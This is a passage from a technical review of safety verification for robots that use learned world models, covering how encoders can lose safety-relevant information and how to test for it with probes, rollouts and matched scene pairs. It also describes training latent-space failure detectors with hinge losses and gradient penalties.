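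Learned encoders can have much larger model errors. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, tried to apply the theorem to a simulated drone that carries a hanging load through a gate, using a learned encoder that compresses 16 variables to 8. The worst model error near the gate was 2.46. The barrier for vertical clearance needed an allowance of about 2.7 to cover that error, but the controller's allowance, set at the 99.5th percentile of observed errors, was 0.36. The allowances for the other two barriers were also too small, so the guarantee did not apply to the drone.

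Wu and colleagues did improve robustness to sensor error by evaluating each barrier at its worst value over all the states that a noisy measurement allows. The drone got through the gate in all 5 runs, compared with 1 of 5 when they used only the best estimate. Unlike a fiber, whose size changes only when the encoder does, this set of states shrinks with a better sensor.

The theorem of Lutkus and colleagues is consistent with the impossibility result because it requires the certified region to contain only latent states to which no unsafe state maps. In the two-variable system with an unstable hidden variable, every latent state has an unsafe state that maps to it, so no such region exists. Reed and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting which encoders they will train, but this can't fix an encoder that already exists.

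With both margins, and D̄ as the largest defect over all reachable fibers, the bound of Mootz and colleagues becomes:

h(x) ≥ −(L·γ/α + D̄)

To turn a negative floor into a safety guarantee, the designer raises the barrier's threshold by the whole margin and checks that the controller can still satisfy the barrier condition at the stricter boundary. The same idea appears later, when a temporal-logic formula is tightened by an error bound. The margins have to be added because neither can be inferred from the other. The two-variable system has γ = 0 and an infinite defect, while the two vehicles have γ = 1 and a defect of zero.

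### How ordinary training discards what matters

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common way of training world models can leave an unstable variable out of the latent state. The loss it studies rewards accurate prediction of the next latent state and adds a regulariser that prevents collapse by pushing the latent states towards a standard Gaussian distribution. The paper constructs linear systems in which an encoder minimises both parts of this loss while discarding every unstable direction.

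Suppose some variables decay, others grow, and the growing ones don't affect the decaying ones. An encoder that keeps only the decaying variables can then predict them perfectly. If those variables have a Gaussian distribution, rescaling them also satisfies the regulariser, so nothing in the loss favours keeping the growing variables.

The proof shows only that training can end this way. In Toso and colleagues' tests on a simulated cart and pole, a linear controller built on such a model failed to balance the pole in all ten trials. But planners that searched over action sequences with the same model succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of trials, so the latent state had kept more information than the linear controller could use.

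To fix this, they add a loss that trains a second network to reconstruct the sequence of actions from the first and last latent states of a short window. This loss penalises the encoder for discarding anything the actions have changed. With it in place of the regulariser, the linear controller balanced the pole in every trial. For linear systems, they prove that if the reconstruction is perfect, the encoder preserves every direction that the actions can reach within the window.

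This helps only with facts the robot can influence. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, had already proved that objectives of this kind can merge states that require different actions, because they may keep only what the agent controls. A car's representation, for example, must include the colour of the traffic light, which the car cannot change. An encoder that Mootz and colleagues trained with the action-reconstruction loss dropped an obstacle in plain view, as the scene pairs in the next section show. Rakelly and colleagues also found that requiring the representation to predict the immediate reward does not fix the objective. The similar worry for safety is that a latent state may reveal whether rice has spilled but not whether the bottle is full.

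For linear systems, an engineer can check whether the encoder's losses matter before training a controller. Let the matrix A describe how the state evolves without any action, and let z = Cx. The test of Mootz and colleagues has three steps:

- Find the hidden directions, those that never affect z, now or later. These are the vectors v with CAᵏv = 0 for every k ≥ 0.
- Among these, find the directions that grow by themselves.
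- Check whether h changes along any of them.

If h does not change, it is "safety-detectable", and every calibrated barrier carries over to the physical system with a finite margin. If h does change, no continuous certificate exists. The result assumes, among other things, that h is linear up to a constant, that the visible part of the state stays bounded, and that no hidden direction lies exactly between growth and decay. Stabilising the whole system requires more, because the encoder must then reveal every direction that does not decay. A safety proof can hold even if a hidden variable grows without limit, provided h does not depend on that variable.

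### The cartpole experiment

Such matrices are not available for most learned encoders, so Mootz and colleagues tested whether the two margins could be estimated from data. They again used the cart and pole, this time with small neural encoders that map the four physical variables to two latent ones. All the encoders trained on the same 40 runs of an expert controller, with losses for predicting the latent motion and imitating the expert. One variant added a safety-readout loss, which penalised the encoder if a linear function of the latent state could not recover the cart's position. They trained 30 encoders of each variant from matched random seeds.

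The two variants imitated the expert equally well. Adding the readout loss cut the typical error in recovering the cart's position from 0.139 metres to 0.006 metres, and the median estimated fiber defect from 0.803 to 0.032, with no overlap between the variants. Since h = 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position in metres, a defect of 0.8 covers most of the range from the centre of the track to its edge. In the worst cases, the plain encoders gave nearly the same latent state to a cart near the centre and a cart about 1.5 metres away.

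The latent-model error overlapped between the two kinds of encoder. It ranged from 0.23 to 2.27 for the plain encoders and from 0.38 to 3.49 for the readout encoders, with a somewhat higher average for the readout encoders. An engineer choosing between encoders by prediction error would therefore have had no reason to prefer the ones that kept the cart's position.

To test whether the bound was useful, Mootz and colleagues compared the highest value each calibrated barrier could take with the sum of the two estimated margins. If the sum exceeds that value, the bound is vacuous because it certifies no state. The estimated bound was non-vacuous for 29 of the 30 readout encoders and for none of the 29 plain ones. They excluded one plain encoder because its controller drove the cart off the track. The typical size of the margins roughly accounts for the difference. For the plain encoders, the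 average model-error margin of 0.195 plus the median defect gives 0.998, while the barrier can never exceed 1 and calibration lowers it further. For the readout encoders, the same sum is 0.345 + 0.032 = 0.377.

The figure of 29 out of 30 depends on the rate α, which the designers set to 4. With α = 1, only 3 readout encoders had a non-vacuous bound, and with α = 8, all 30 did. No plain encoder had one at any tested value of α, because α affects the model-error margin and not the defect.

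The result is weak evidence about how safely the controllers behaved, since 59 of the 60 kept the cart on the track. But in the excluded encoder's failed run, the cart reached the edge of the track while the barrier value was still 0.26, which suggests that a large encoder defect can hide an unsafe state.

None of these estimates certifies anything. Mootz and colleagues estimated the defect by comparing visited states with similar latent states, which can miss states that no run visited. They also searched along a fiber for the lowest h, but this search can miss disconnected parts of the fiber or include states the system can't reach. The estimate may therefore be too low or too high. The encoders were also tiny, took the physical state as input, and learned from true positions and velocities. World models that learn from images lack these advantages. The theory covers smooth encoders without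 memory, so it does not yet apply to a model like DreamerV3, whose latent state is partly discrete and depends on the past.

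## Testing a trained encoder for lost safety information

Computing a fiber defect requires the true physical state, which few robots that work from camera images record. But most projects have recordings labelled safe or unsafe, which are enough to test a trained encoder. The easiest test is whether a simple detector can read the current label from the latent state. The next is whether the world model predicts future labels correctly, and the last is a direct search for safe and unsafe situations that the encoder has merged. A failed test is good evidence that safety information is missing, but an encoder can pass all three and still have dropped a hazard that nobody recorded.

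### A linear probe and an information score

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from another network's internal vectors, without changing that network. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and turns it into a probability. A probe's accuracy can be misleading when unsafe frames are rare. If 90 per cent of frames are safe, a probe that always predicts "safe" is 90 per cent accurate.

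Kim and colleagues therefore estimate mutual information, the amount by which seeing an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody knows the true probability of each label given an image, so they substitute the probability Q(Y|X) that the probe assigns:

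I(Y;X) ≥ H(Y) − H(P,Q), where H(P,Q) = −E[log Q(Y|X)]

H(P,Q) is the probe's average log loss, which rises when the probe gives the correct label a lower probability. No predictor can have an average log loss below H(Y|X), so the right-hand side is a lower bound on the mutual information. Dividing this bound by H(Y) gives a score of at most 1. A probe that only repeats the overall rate of unsafe frames scores 0, and an overconfident one can score below 0. Kim and colleagues first rescale the probe's outputs using separate calibration data to limit overconfidence.

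Suppose 10 per cent of wax frames are overheated, so that H(Y) is 0.469 bits. The wax looks solid in 80 per cent of frames, and 5 per cent of those are overheated. It looks melted in the other 20 per cent, and 30 per cent of those are overheated. "Safe" is the better guess in both groups, so looking at the image leaves the accuracy at 90 per cent. But the image does reduce the uncertainty, to 0.8 × 0.286 + 0.2 × 0.881 = 0.405 bits, which gives a score of (0.469 − 0.405)/0.469, or about 0.14.

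Kim and colleagues applied the score to both kitchen tasks. Balanced accuracy in this table is the average of the accuracy on safe frames and the accuracy on unsafe frames, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Task | Input | Information score | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wax | Colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax | Infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax | Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
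| Rice | Colour | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice | Touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice | Both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

The information scores for the wax differ by a factor of nearly four, but an engineer who looked only at plain accuracy might accept the colour camera, since its 0.870 isn't far below 0.969. Balanced accuracy would also have revealed the problem, so the main lesson is probably to avoid plain accuracy.

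Small differences in the score mean little. The wax results come from 40 trajectories, a tenth of which were used for evaluation. In the simulated vehicle that overheats in a hot region, infrared alone scored 0.909 and infrared with colour scored 0.903. Adding an input can't lower the true mutual information, so the drop must come from error in the estimate.

A low score has several possible causes. The latent state may contain the fact in a form that a linear probe can't read. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) passed the state of a simulated cart and pole through an invertible nonlinear map, which preserves all the information. A linear probe recovered the state poorly, while a small neural network recovered it perfectly. A nonlinear probe is therefore worth trying before concluding that the encoder lost the fact. If that fails too,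 training a new network to predict the label directly from the images helps separate the remaining causes. If the new network succeeds, the original encoder has discarded information that the camera recorded.

### What a successful probe may have learned

A high score needs scrutiny as well, because the probe may have learned the predicate from its training labels. Researchers studying language models met this problem first. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to tag parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each distinct word a random tag and retrained the probes on those tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on the real tags and 92.8 per cent on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent.

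Grammar can't help a probe predict random tags, so the first probe must have memorised a tag for nearly every word. It could have learned the real tags the same way, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on them is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between accuracy on real tags and on random tags selectivity, and prefer probes with a large gap. They also point out that if a representation loses nothing from its input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

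How much it matters that a probe learns a safety predicate by itself depends on what the engineer wants to know. It does no harm if the engineer is asking whether the latent state still contains the fact, since the probe could not generalise to new cases unless the necessary information were there. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity on related grounds, arguing that it favours probes that are bad at memorising and that more complex probes are less likely to mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the vectors came from a randomly initialised model, so the random-tag control measures the representation as well as the probe. But if the engineer is asking whether the world model tracks the predicate in its predictions, a probe that mostly learned the predicate by itself is weak evidence.

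A probe can also learn a shortcut that will fail in use. Frames from one video look alike, so a probe can memorise which videos ended badly and pass a test on other frames from the same videos. Holding out whole videos for testing prevents this. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes the equivalent argument for words, where a probe can't rely on memorised answers if the test words never appeared in training.

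A probe can also use elapsed time as a shortcut, even when the data are split by trajectory. Wax on a hotplate tends to overheat late in a recording, so a probe could do well by estimating how long the pan has been there. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar problem in language models, where the correct label depends partly on a state's position in a chain of reasoning. It shuffles the real labels among states at the same position and trains a second probe on them, which can learn only the success rate at each position. The probe trained on the unshuffled labels has to outperform this second probe. For the wax, an engineer could shuffle labels among frames recorded equally long after heating began.

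An untrained encoder is a useful baseline. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate the force on a robot's wrist from the latent states of several networks that received the force reading as an input. They report R², which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. A network with random weights reached 0.91, and one trained to predict future force reached 0.88, so training had not added this information. A third network received the same inputs but was trained to predict only its own future embeddings, and its R² was −0.16. This training had made the force unreadable from the latent states, although it was readable with random weights.

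Probes on features from other pretrained models are also a baseline. In *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026), a probe on a latent trained for a robot task located an object with a typical error of 30 millimetres, and a probe on features from a general image classifier did equally well. For a collision predicate, the size of the error matters more than the tie, because a detector with that error can't reliably tell whether a gripper is touching an object or is a centimetre away.

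### Open-loop rollouts

Planners and model checkers mostly use predicted latent states, while the probes described so far read encodings of real observations. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated the difference by giving a planner the exact state of the cart and pole but adding noise to its transition model. The probes remained perfect, but the controller's performance fell. Similarly, *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a world model that matched or beat another model on every probe in a navigation task but gave worse results when used for planning.

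An open-loop rollout tests the world model's predictions. The model receives a few real observations and then a recorded sequence of actions, and it predicts the following latent states without further observations. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compare the last predicted latent state with the encoding of the real observation at that time. For DreamerV3 on the cart and pole, the agreement after 10 steps was about 95 per cent when the model received the physical state and 64 per cent when it received images. Errors were larger at high speeds, which is a problem for predicates about stopping in time. With a collapsed encoder, the predicted and encoded states would match perfectly, so this test complements the probe but can't replace it.

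Kim and colleagues check the safety label instead. They give the model 3 time steps of history, have it predict 16 more, and compare the predicted outcome with the real one. Together with the probe, this test helps distinguish two problems. In an estimation gap, whether the situation is unsafe now can't be determined from the observations. For example, a colour camera can't show that wax is hot. In a prediction gap, the failure is recognisable once it happens but can't be foreseen, for example because an opaque bottle may or may not contain rice. A low probe score suggests an estimation gap, while a high probe score with poor predictions suggests a prediction gap, although an inaccurate transition model can produce the same pattern.

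For the wax, the colour-only model predicted the correct outcome in 83 per cent of rollouts, which is worse than always answering "safe", since 90 per cent of them ended safely. The model that also used infrared was correct in 98 per cent. The two models missed similar shares of the unsafe outcomes, about 18 and 20 per cent, but the colour-only model gave false alarms in 17 per cent of the safe rollouts, compared with fewer than 1 per cent for the model with infrared. In one of these false alarms, the robot lifted the pan off the hotplate and the colour-only model still predicted that the wax would overheat.

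False alarms may have caused the failures here, although they are usually the less dangerous kind of error. The safety filter switches control to a fallback policy trained on the world model's predictions. If the model predicts overheating whether or not the arm lifts the pan, training does little to favour lifting it. The colour-only filter often intervened before the wax reached the limit, but its fallback policy left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials.

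The rice task shows how an average over rollouts can hide a prediction gap. The colour-only model was right in 98.2 per cent of rollouts and the model with a touch sensor in 98.5 per cent. Kim and colleagues then had the arm tip a full bottle 50 times and recorded the highest spill probability each model predicted for the action chunk (a short sequence of actions) that caused the spill. The colour-only model gave a probability below 0.2 for more than half of these chunks, while the model with touch did so for one.

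Missing information doesn't fully explain those low probabilities. The bottle was empty in half of the training trajectories, so a model that couldn't tell whether it was full should have predicted a spill with a probability of roughly one half when the tilt was large enough to cause one. The overall average probably looked good because most rollouts were easy, since there was no dangerous tilt or the rice was already on the plate. A better test is to start each rollout shortly before a failure and report those cases separately. Comparing the two models only on rollouts where they disagreed also exposed the problem, since the model with touch was right in about three-quarters of them.

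Rollouts on recorded actions do not test new actions. Tan and colleagues simulated a finger pushing objects that glide with different amounts of drag. A probe read the drag from one model's latent state almost perfectly, but that model wrongly predicted longer glides for objects with more drag. The researchers concluded that neither a good probe score nor accurate predictions on recorded actions showed how well a model would predict the effect of a new action.

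A controller can perform poorly even when the labels in its latent space are good. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) built failure classifiers and safety filters on the same five image networks. In a driving task, the classifier built on DINOv2 correlated more strongly with the simulator's ground truth than the one built on VC1 (0.93 against 0.79). But when they trained the image networks further along with the filters, the DINOv2 filter averaged 36 violations per episode and the VC1 filter 19.

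### Counting safe and unsafe cases that share a cell

Probes and rollouts report averages, so neither shows which situations the encoder has merged. By the fiber argument, any detector must treat two situations with the same latent state alike. But in recorded data, no two images produce exactly the same latent state, so no fiber will ever appear mixed. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent states into clusters and similar actions into bins. A cell is one cluster combined with one bin. They label each recorded transition (a situation and the action taken in it) as a hazard if it leads to a failure that the robot's backup manoeuvre can't prevent.

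The overlap of an encoder is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard. It equals the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter must refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard. To prove this, let cell j contain a_j safe transitions and b_j hazards. The filter has to refuse every cell with b_j ≥ 1, and in doing so it refuses all the safe transitions in those cells. The share it refuses is therefore at least

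D₀ = (sum of a_j over cells with b_j ≥ 1) / (sum of a_j over all cells)

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells and no others reaches this minimum.

Suppose one cell holds 50 safe transitions and no hazards, a second holds 30 safe transitions and 1 hazard, and a third holds 20 safe transitions and 9 hazards. The overlap is (30 + 20)/100 = 0.5. The single hazard in the second cell adds 30 safe transitions to the overlap, more than the 20 added by the nine hazards in the third, so one wrong "unsafe" label in a large cell can raise the overlap a lot.

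The overlap also depends on how finely one divides the space. Any encoder would have an overlap of 0 if every transition had its own cell, and 1 if all transitions shared a single cell. Mootz and colleagues used 100 clusters and 9 action bins for 96,000 transitions, about 17 per cent of them hazards. Each cell therefore held roughly 18 hazards on average, so an encoder that mixed safe and unsafe transitions at random would have an overlap close to 1. The overlap has little meaning by itself, but it is useful for comparing encoders on the same data with the same number of cells.

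### Matched scene pairs

A matched scene pair tests whether an encoder has kept one particular fact. Mootz and colleagues simulated a ball that a planner pushes through a U-shaped maze, with a block placed at random in each episode. The encoder receives a camera image that shows the block, along with the ball's position and velocity, which give no indication of it. The two scenes in a pair have the same ball position, velocity, goal and action. Only the block's position differs, so that the action leads to a collision in one scene and is safe in the other.

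They made 600 such pairs and used them to compare three ways of building a filter:

- The planner latent comes from a world model trained without safety labels. A classifier learns to recognise hazards from it afterwards.
- The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of world model, with an extra loss for predicting the safety labels.
- The safety latent comes from a separate encoder that learns from the safety labels alone. The planner keeps using the original world model.

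For each latent, they trained a classifier and set its threshold to accept about 2 per cent of hazards (a later section explains the method). They then ran the same planner with each classifier as a filter.

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs in one cell | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Scene pairs separated by the filter | 0 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
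| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The planner latent had lost almost all information about the block. The typical distance between the latent states of the two scenes in a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between unrelated scenes. The filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it never distinguished a blocked path from a clear one. The camera images did contain the block, since the separate encoder recovered it from them.

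The filter on the planner latent had an overall miss rate of only 1.8 per cent, but it accepted 15.3 per cent of block hazards, which are collisions that would not have happened without the block. The overall rate was low because most hazards involved the maze walls, which the filter could avoid by knowing the ball's position. Block hazards made up at most about 12 per cent of all hazards (1.8/15.3), and that figure assumes the filter accepted no wall hazards. It is therefore important to report miss rates separately for each cause of failure, particularly the rare ones. The overall rate will look even better in a deployment where such obstacles are rarer than in the test data.

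Because it refused fewer safe actions, the filter on the safety latent let the planner reach 72 per cent of the reachable goals, as many as it reached without a filter. Collisions with a wall or the block ended about 7 per cent of all episodes with this filter and 48 per cent without one. The other two filters kept the planner from reaching most goals. They also allowed wall collisions in at most 1 per cent of episodes, against 6 per cent for the filter on the safety latent, perhaps partly because the ball so often stood still.

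The refusal rate can be much lower than the overlap, because a classifier can make different decisions within a cell. On the planner latent, the overlap was 96 per cent, but the trained classifiers refused 30 per cent of safe actions. The refusal rate also depends on the classifier. Mootz and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the full physical state, including the block's position, and it refused 26 per cent of safe actions, more than the one trained on the safety latent. The full state had lost no information, so the difference must come from how easily the classifier could learn from each input.

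Scene pairs are the most direct of these tests. They are easy to make in a simulator and often possible with real equipment. For the warehouse robot, an engineer could photograph the same aisle with and without a pallet and compare the two latent states. However, someone has to choose which fact to vary, so scene pairs cannot test for hazards that nobody has thought of.

### Remedies

The remedy depends on where the information was lost. If the sensor never records the fact, the obvious remedy is to add one that does. Kim and colleagues found a partial alternative that needs the infrared camera only during training. Their world model receives only colour images but is trained to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. When the safety filter used this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

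The information score did not improve, at 0.15 compared with 0.221 for the ordinary colour-only model. This makes sense because no training method can put temperature into a colour image. The model does seem to account better for the consequences of actions, such as that lifting the pan reduces the risk of overheating. Kim and colleagues could not determine whether this came from a better latent state or better predictions.

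The new filter responded appropriately but still at the wrong time. It intervened at an average infrared intensity of 0.52, with a wide spread, while the filter that received infrared images intervened at 0.70, just below the limit of 0.75. Early and erratic lifting may be acceptable for a robot that only has to keep wax from burning, but it is a serious flaw for a labelling function because the label "overheated" would still be unreliable.

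The rise in the rollout score is also less convincing than it first appears, and the 20 successful lifts are better evidence. Kim and colleagues report that the F1 score for the label "safe", which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.899 to 0.943. But about 90 per cent of the rollouts in the original comparison ended safely, so always answering "safe" would score about 0.947 on them.

Extra prediction targets may not work in every setting. In Tan and colleagues' simulation, an object's stiffness could be read from a model that received only images but had learned to predict touch readings (R² = 0.43), and not from a model that received touch readings without predicting them. On a real robot, force could be read only from the model that both received and predicted it. Learning to predict it from images alone was not enough. Supervision can teach an encoder to keep information that is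 in its input, but the real camera images may have contained too little information about force.

Kim and colleagues responded to a prediction gap like the one with the rice by lowering the filter's threshold and leaving the model unchanged. The section on bounding the detector's error covers this adjustment.

When the fact is in the images but the encoder drops it, safety labels can help, depending on how they are used in training. In the maze, adding a label loss to the world model changed little. One possible reason is that so few labels depended on the block that ignoring it barely raised the label loss, and that the world model's other losses did not penalize the encoder for dropping it. The separate encoder, which was not trained on the world model's losses, did keep the block.

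That comparison covers one maze and one world model, and the designs differ in more than the use of labels. The separate encoder is a convolutional network that produces 20 numbers, while the other two are transformers that produce 192. Mootz and colleagues trained the separate encoder three times and the other two once each. A joint model with a different architecture or a larger weight on the label loss might close some of the gap.

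Tabbara and colleagues offer some evidence from other tasks that letting a safety objective change the encoder helps. They trained each of 18 filters twice, first with the image network frozen and then with it adjustable, and only two had more violations with the adjustable network. In the driving task, however, most of the adjusted filters completed fewer episodes successfully. Changing the encoder also made the existing transition model unusable, because that model had learned to predict the old latent states.

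A separate safety encoder avoids that problem, but it is of limited use for verification because it needs a real image. A model checker works mostly with latent states that the world model has predicted, which have no image. To label those states, an engineer has to give the safety encoder its own transition model, decode each prediction into an image first, or train a detector on the world model's latent state and accept the loss of any safety information that state leaves out.

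## Training a detector on the latent state

A detector that reads the world model's latent state can label predicted states as well as encoded images, because both are vectors in the same space. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built such detectors for failures that are easy for people to see but hard to write as an inequality, such as sweets spilling from a bag.

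### From labelled images to a failure set

The method has four steps:

- Record the robot's observations, including some failures, and label each one "safe" or "failed".
- Encode each observation as a latent state z.
- Train a small neural network ℓ to output a positive number on the safe latent states and a negative number on the failed ones.
- Treat every latent state with ℓ(z) < 0 as failed. These states make up the learned failure set.

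The network ℓ is a margin function, like h in the earlier sections, but it reads latent states and learns from yes-or-no labels. Training minimises this loss:

mean over safe states of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + mean over failed states of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

Each half is a hinge loss, which is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least δ. The designer chooses δ, which must be positive. If it were zero, a network that output 0 everywhere would have a perfect loss. With δ = 1, some typical outputs cost the following:

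| Output ℓ(z) | Loss if the state is safe | Loss if the state has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

For a safe state, an output of 3.0 is correct and has zero loss. An output of 0.2 has the right sign but is below the margin of 1, so its loss is 0.8. An output of −0.5 has the wrong sign, and its loss is 1.5.

The failure set covers only failures that have already happened. To find the states from which failure is unavoidable, Nakamura and colleagues compute a value function V from ℓ and the world model:

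V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′)}

Here z′ is the state that the model predicts after action a. V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can, so a negative value means that the robot cannot avoid failure. Because V accounts for future failures, annotators only have to recognise a failure once it is visible. A model checker explores future states itself, so for verification the label comes from the sign of ℓ.

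### Tests of the learned failure set

In the simplest test, a simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the simulator supplied the labels. Nakamura and colleagues could calculate exactly which states were doomed, and the sign of V was right for 97.6 per cent of states. V wrongly classed 0.3 per cent of all states as safe, which is about 1.4 per cent of the doomed ones. A filter given the true position and the true obstacle wrongly classed 1.1 per cent of all states as safe. These figures measure the accuracy of V, so they are indirect evidence about ℓ, but a badly misplaced failure set would probably have made V inaccurate too.

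The second task's predicate is harder to write over images. A simulated arm lifts a green block from between two red ones. It may touch, push and tilt the red blocks, but it fails if either one falls over. In one run that ended with the blocks on the table, ℓ became negative only in the last frame, at step 28, while V became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share with a fallen block from 36 to 20 per cent. The remaining failures could be due to errors in ℓ, V or the world model, and the result doesn't show which.

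The third task used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The recordings consisted of 1,000 trajectories of random actions, 150 trajectories in which the arm picked up the bag without spilling, and 150 in which it spilled. A deliberately bad lifting policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet fell out.

The same filter prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but failed with some bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect the transition model was the cause. The encoder probably maps bags that look alike to similar latent states, but the transition model had only learned how a Skittles bag moves. If so, the failure set may have been correct for the new bags even though the filter could not predict the spill.

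### Choices about labels

The lead author labelled all 1,300 bag trajectories in about two and a half hours, or roughly seven seconds each. Labelling was this fast because a spill is permanent, so one marked frame divides a trajectory into a safe part and a failed part. Predicates for collisions or hot wax would need a mark at the start and end of every violation, because a collision can end and wax can cool.

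The hinge loss requires an output of at least δ on the last safe frame and at most −δ on the first failed frame, a fifteenth of a second later, even if the two images are almost identical. The loss is hardest to satisfy at this transition, where the labels are also least reliable because an annotator could easily be a few frames out. If the failure is marked late, the detector learns to classify the first moments of a spill as safe. It seems sensible to label doubtful frames as failed, which turns those errors into false alarms, or to leave them out of training and report separately how the detector classifies them.

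Failures are usually rare, and Nakamura and colleagues account for this by averaging the loss over each class separately. Suppose there are 1,000 safe frames and 10 failed ones. A network that outputs the same number c for every frame, with c between −δ and δ, has a loss of (δ − c) + (δ + c) = 2δ, so always answering "safe" gives no advantage. If the loss were a plain sum over frames, a constant output of δ would add 2δ for each of the 10 failed frames and nothing for the rest. The average would be only about 0.02δ per frame, even though the detector misses every failure.

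The separate averages also make each failed frame count as much as 100 safe ones, so one safe frame wrongly labelled "failed" has a large effect. This is another reason to recheck the rare labels first.

### Choices about the encoder

Nakamura and colleagues trained the detector together with the world model in both simulations, but trained it after the world model on the real robot. Training it afterwards leaves the latent states unchanged, so an engineer can add a new predicate later and label only part of the data. Joint training can help the encoder keep the relevant information, although it helped very little in the maze comparison of the last section.

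Fine-tuning a pretrained encoder on the safety labels has mixed effects on the detector. In a driving simulator where the failure was a collision, Tabbara and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the correlation between the detector's output and the simulator's ground truth from 0.238 to 0.600 for a version of DINOv2 that summarises the image in one vector, but lowered it from 0.556 to 0.428 for VC1. Across their tasks, encoders trained from scratch on the safety labels alone gave noticeably less accurate detectors than the pretrained ones.

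The detector learns from encoded images but will mostly label predicted states. Nakamura and colleagues therefore limited imagined rollouts in the car task to 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far. One could also roll the model forward along recorded actions, label each predicted state to match the real frame from that moment, and add these examples to the training set.

### Why the output does not measure distance to failure

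The hinge loss is zero for a safe state whether the output is 1 or 30. It therefore does not train the network to give higher outputs to states that are further from failure, and the output may differ widely between equally safe states. Nakamura and colleagues dealt with this by passing the output through tanh, which maps every number to the range from −1 to 1. Outputs of 3 and 6 become 0.995 and 0.99999. The result is saturated, meaning that it is close to 1 on most safe states and close to −1 on most failed ones, with a steep drop in between.

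Saturation doesn't affect a label, which depends only on the margin's sign, but it matters when a filter has to compare actions. The filter in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) selects the action closest to the robot's plan that does not lower the safety value too quickly. With a saturated margin, nearly every action appears equally safe until the robot is about to fail.

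The paper's main theorem concerns steepness. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its value can change per unit of distance. If L_ℓ and L_V are the constants of the margin function and the value function, L_f is that of the dynamics, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, then:

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}, provided γL_f < 1

When L_f is at most 1, the value function is never steeper than the margin function. The paper concludes that a smooth value function requires a smooth margin, but an upper bound shows only that a smooth margin is enough. The condition is also strict, because with γ = 0.995, the value used in training, two nearby states may move apart by at most about 0.5 per cent per step. A tipping bag probably exceeds this limit. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

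The proposed remedy is a gradient penalty, which Tabbara and colleagues also add to their hinge loss. Training picks random points ẑ on the straight lines between safe and failed latent states and penalises the network when its slope there differs from a target β. In the version of Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, the whole loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

- the mean of ℓ over failed states minus its mean over safe states, which pushes the two groups apart
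- the mean of (‖∇ℓ(ẑ)‖ − β)², which keeps the slope near β
- the hinge loss with δ = 0, which penalises any output with the wrong sign

Without the hinge loss, adding a constant to ℓ would change nothing, so the zero level would have no connection with the labels. (Anyone copying the hinge loss should check it first, because both papers misprint it. Tabbara and colleagues swap the safe and failed terms, and the other paper has a minimum where it needs a maximum.)

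Tabbara and colleagues report no comparison of training with and without the penalty, but Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues report one. In a simulated car task, using the same labels, the penalty reduced the largest change in ℓ between consecutive steps from 1.2 to 0.17 on average. The F1 score was 0.991 with the penalty and 0.981 without it, so the smoother function was no worse at classifying.

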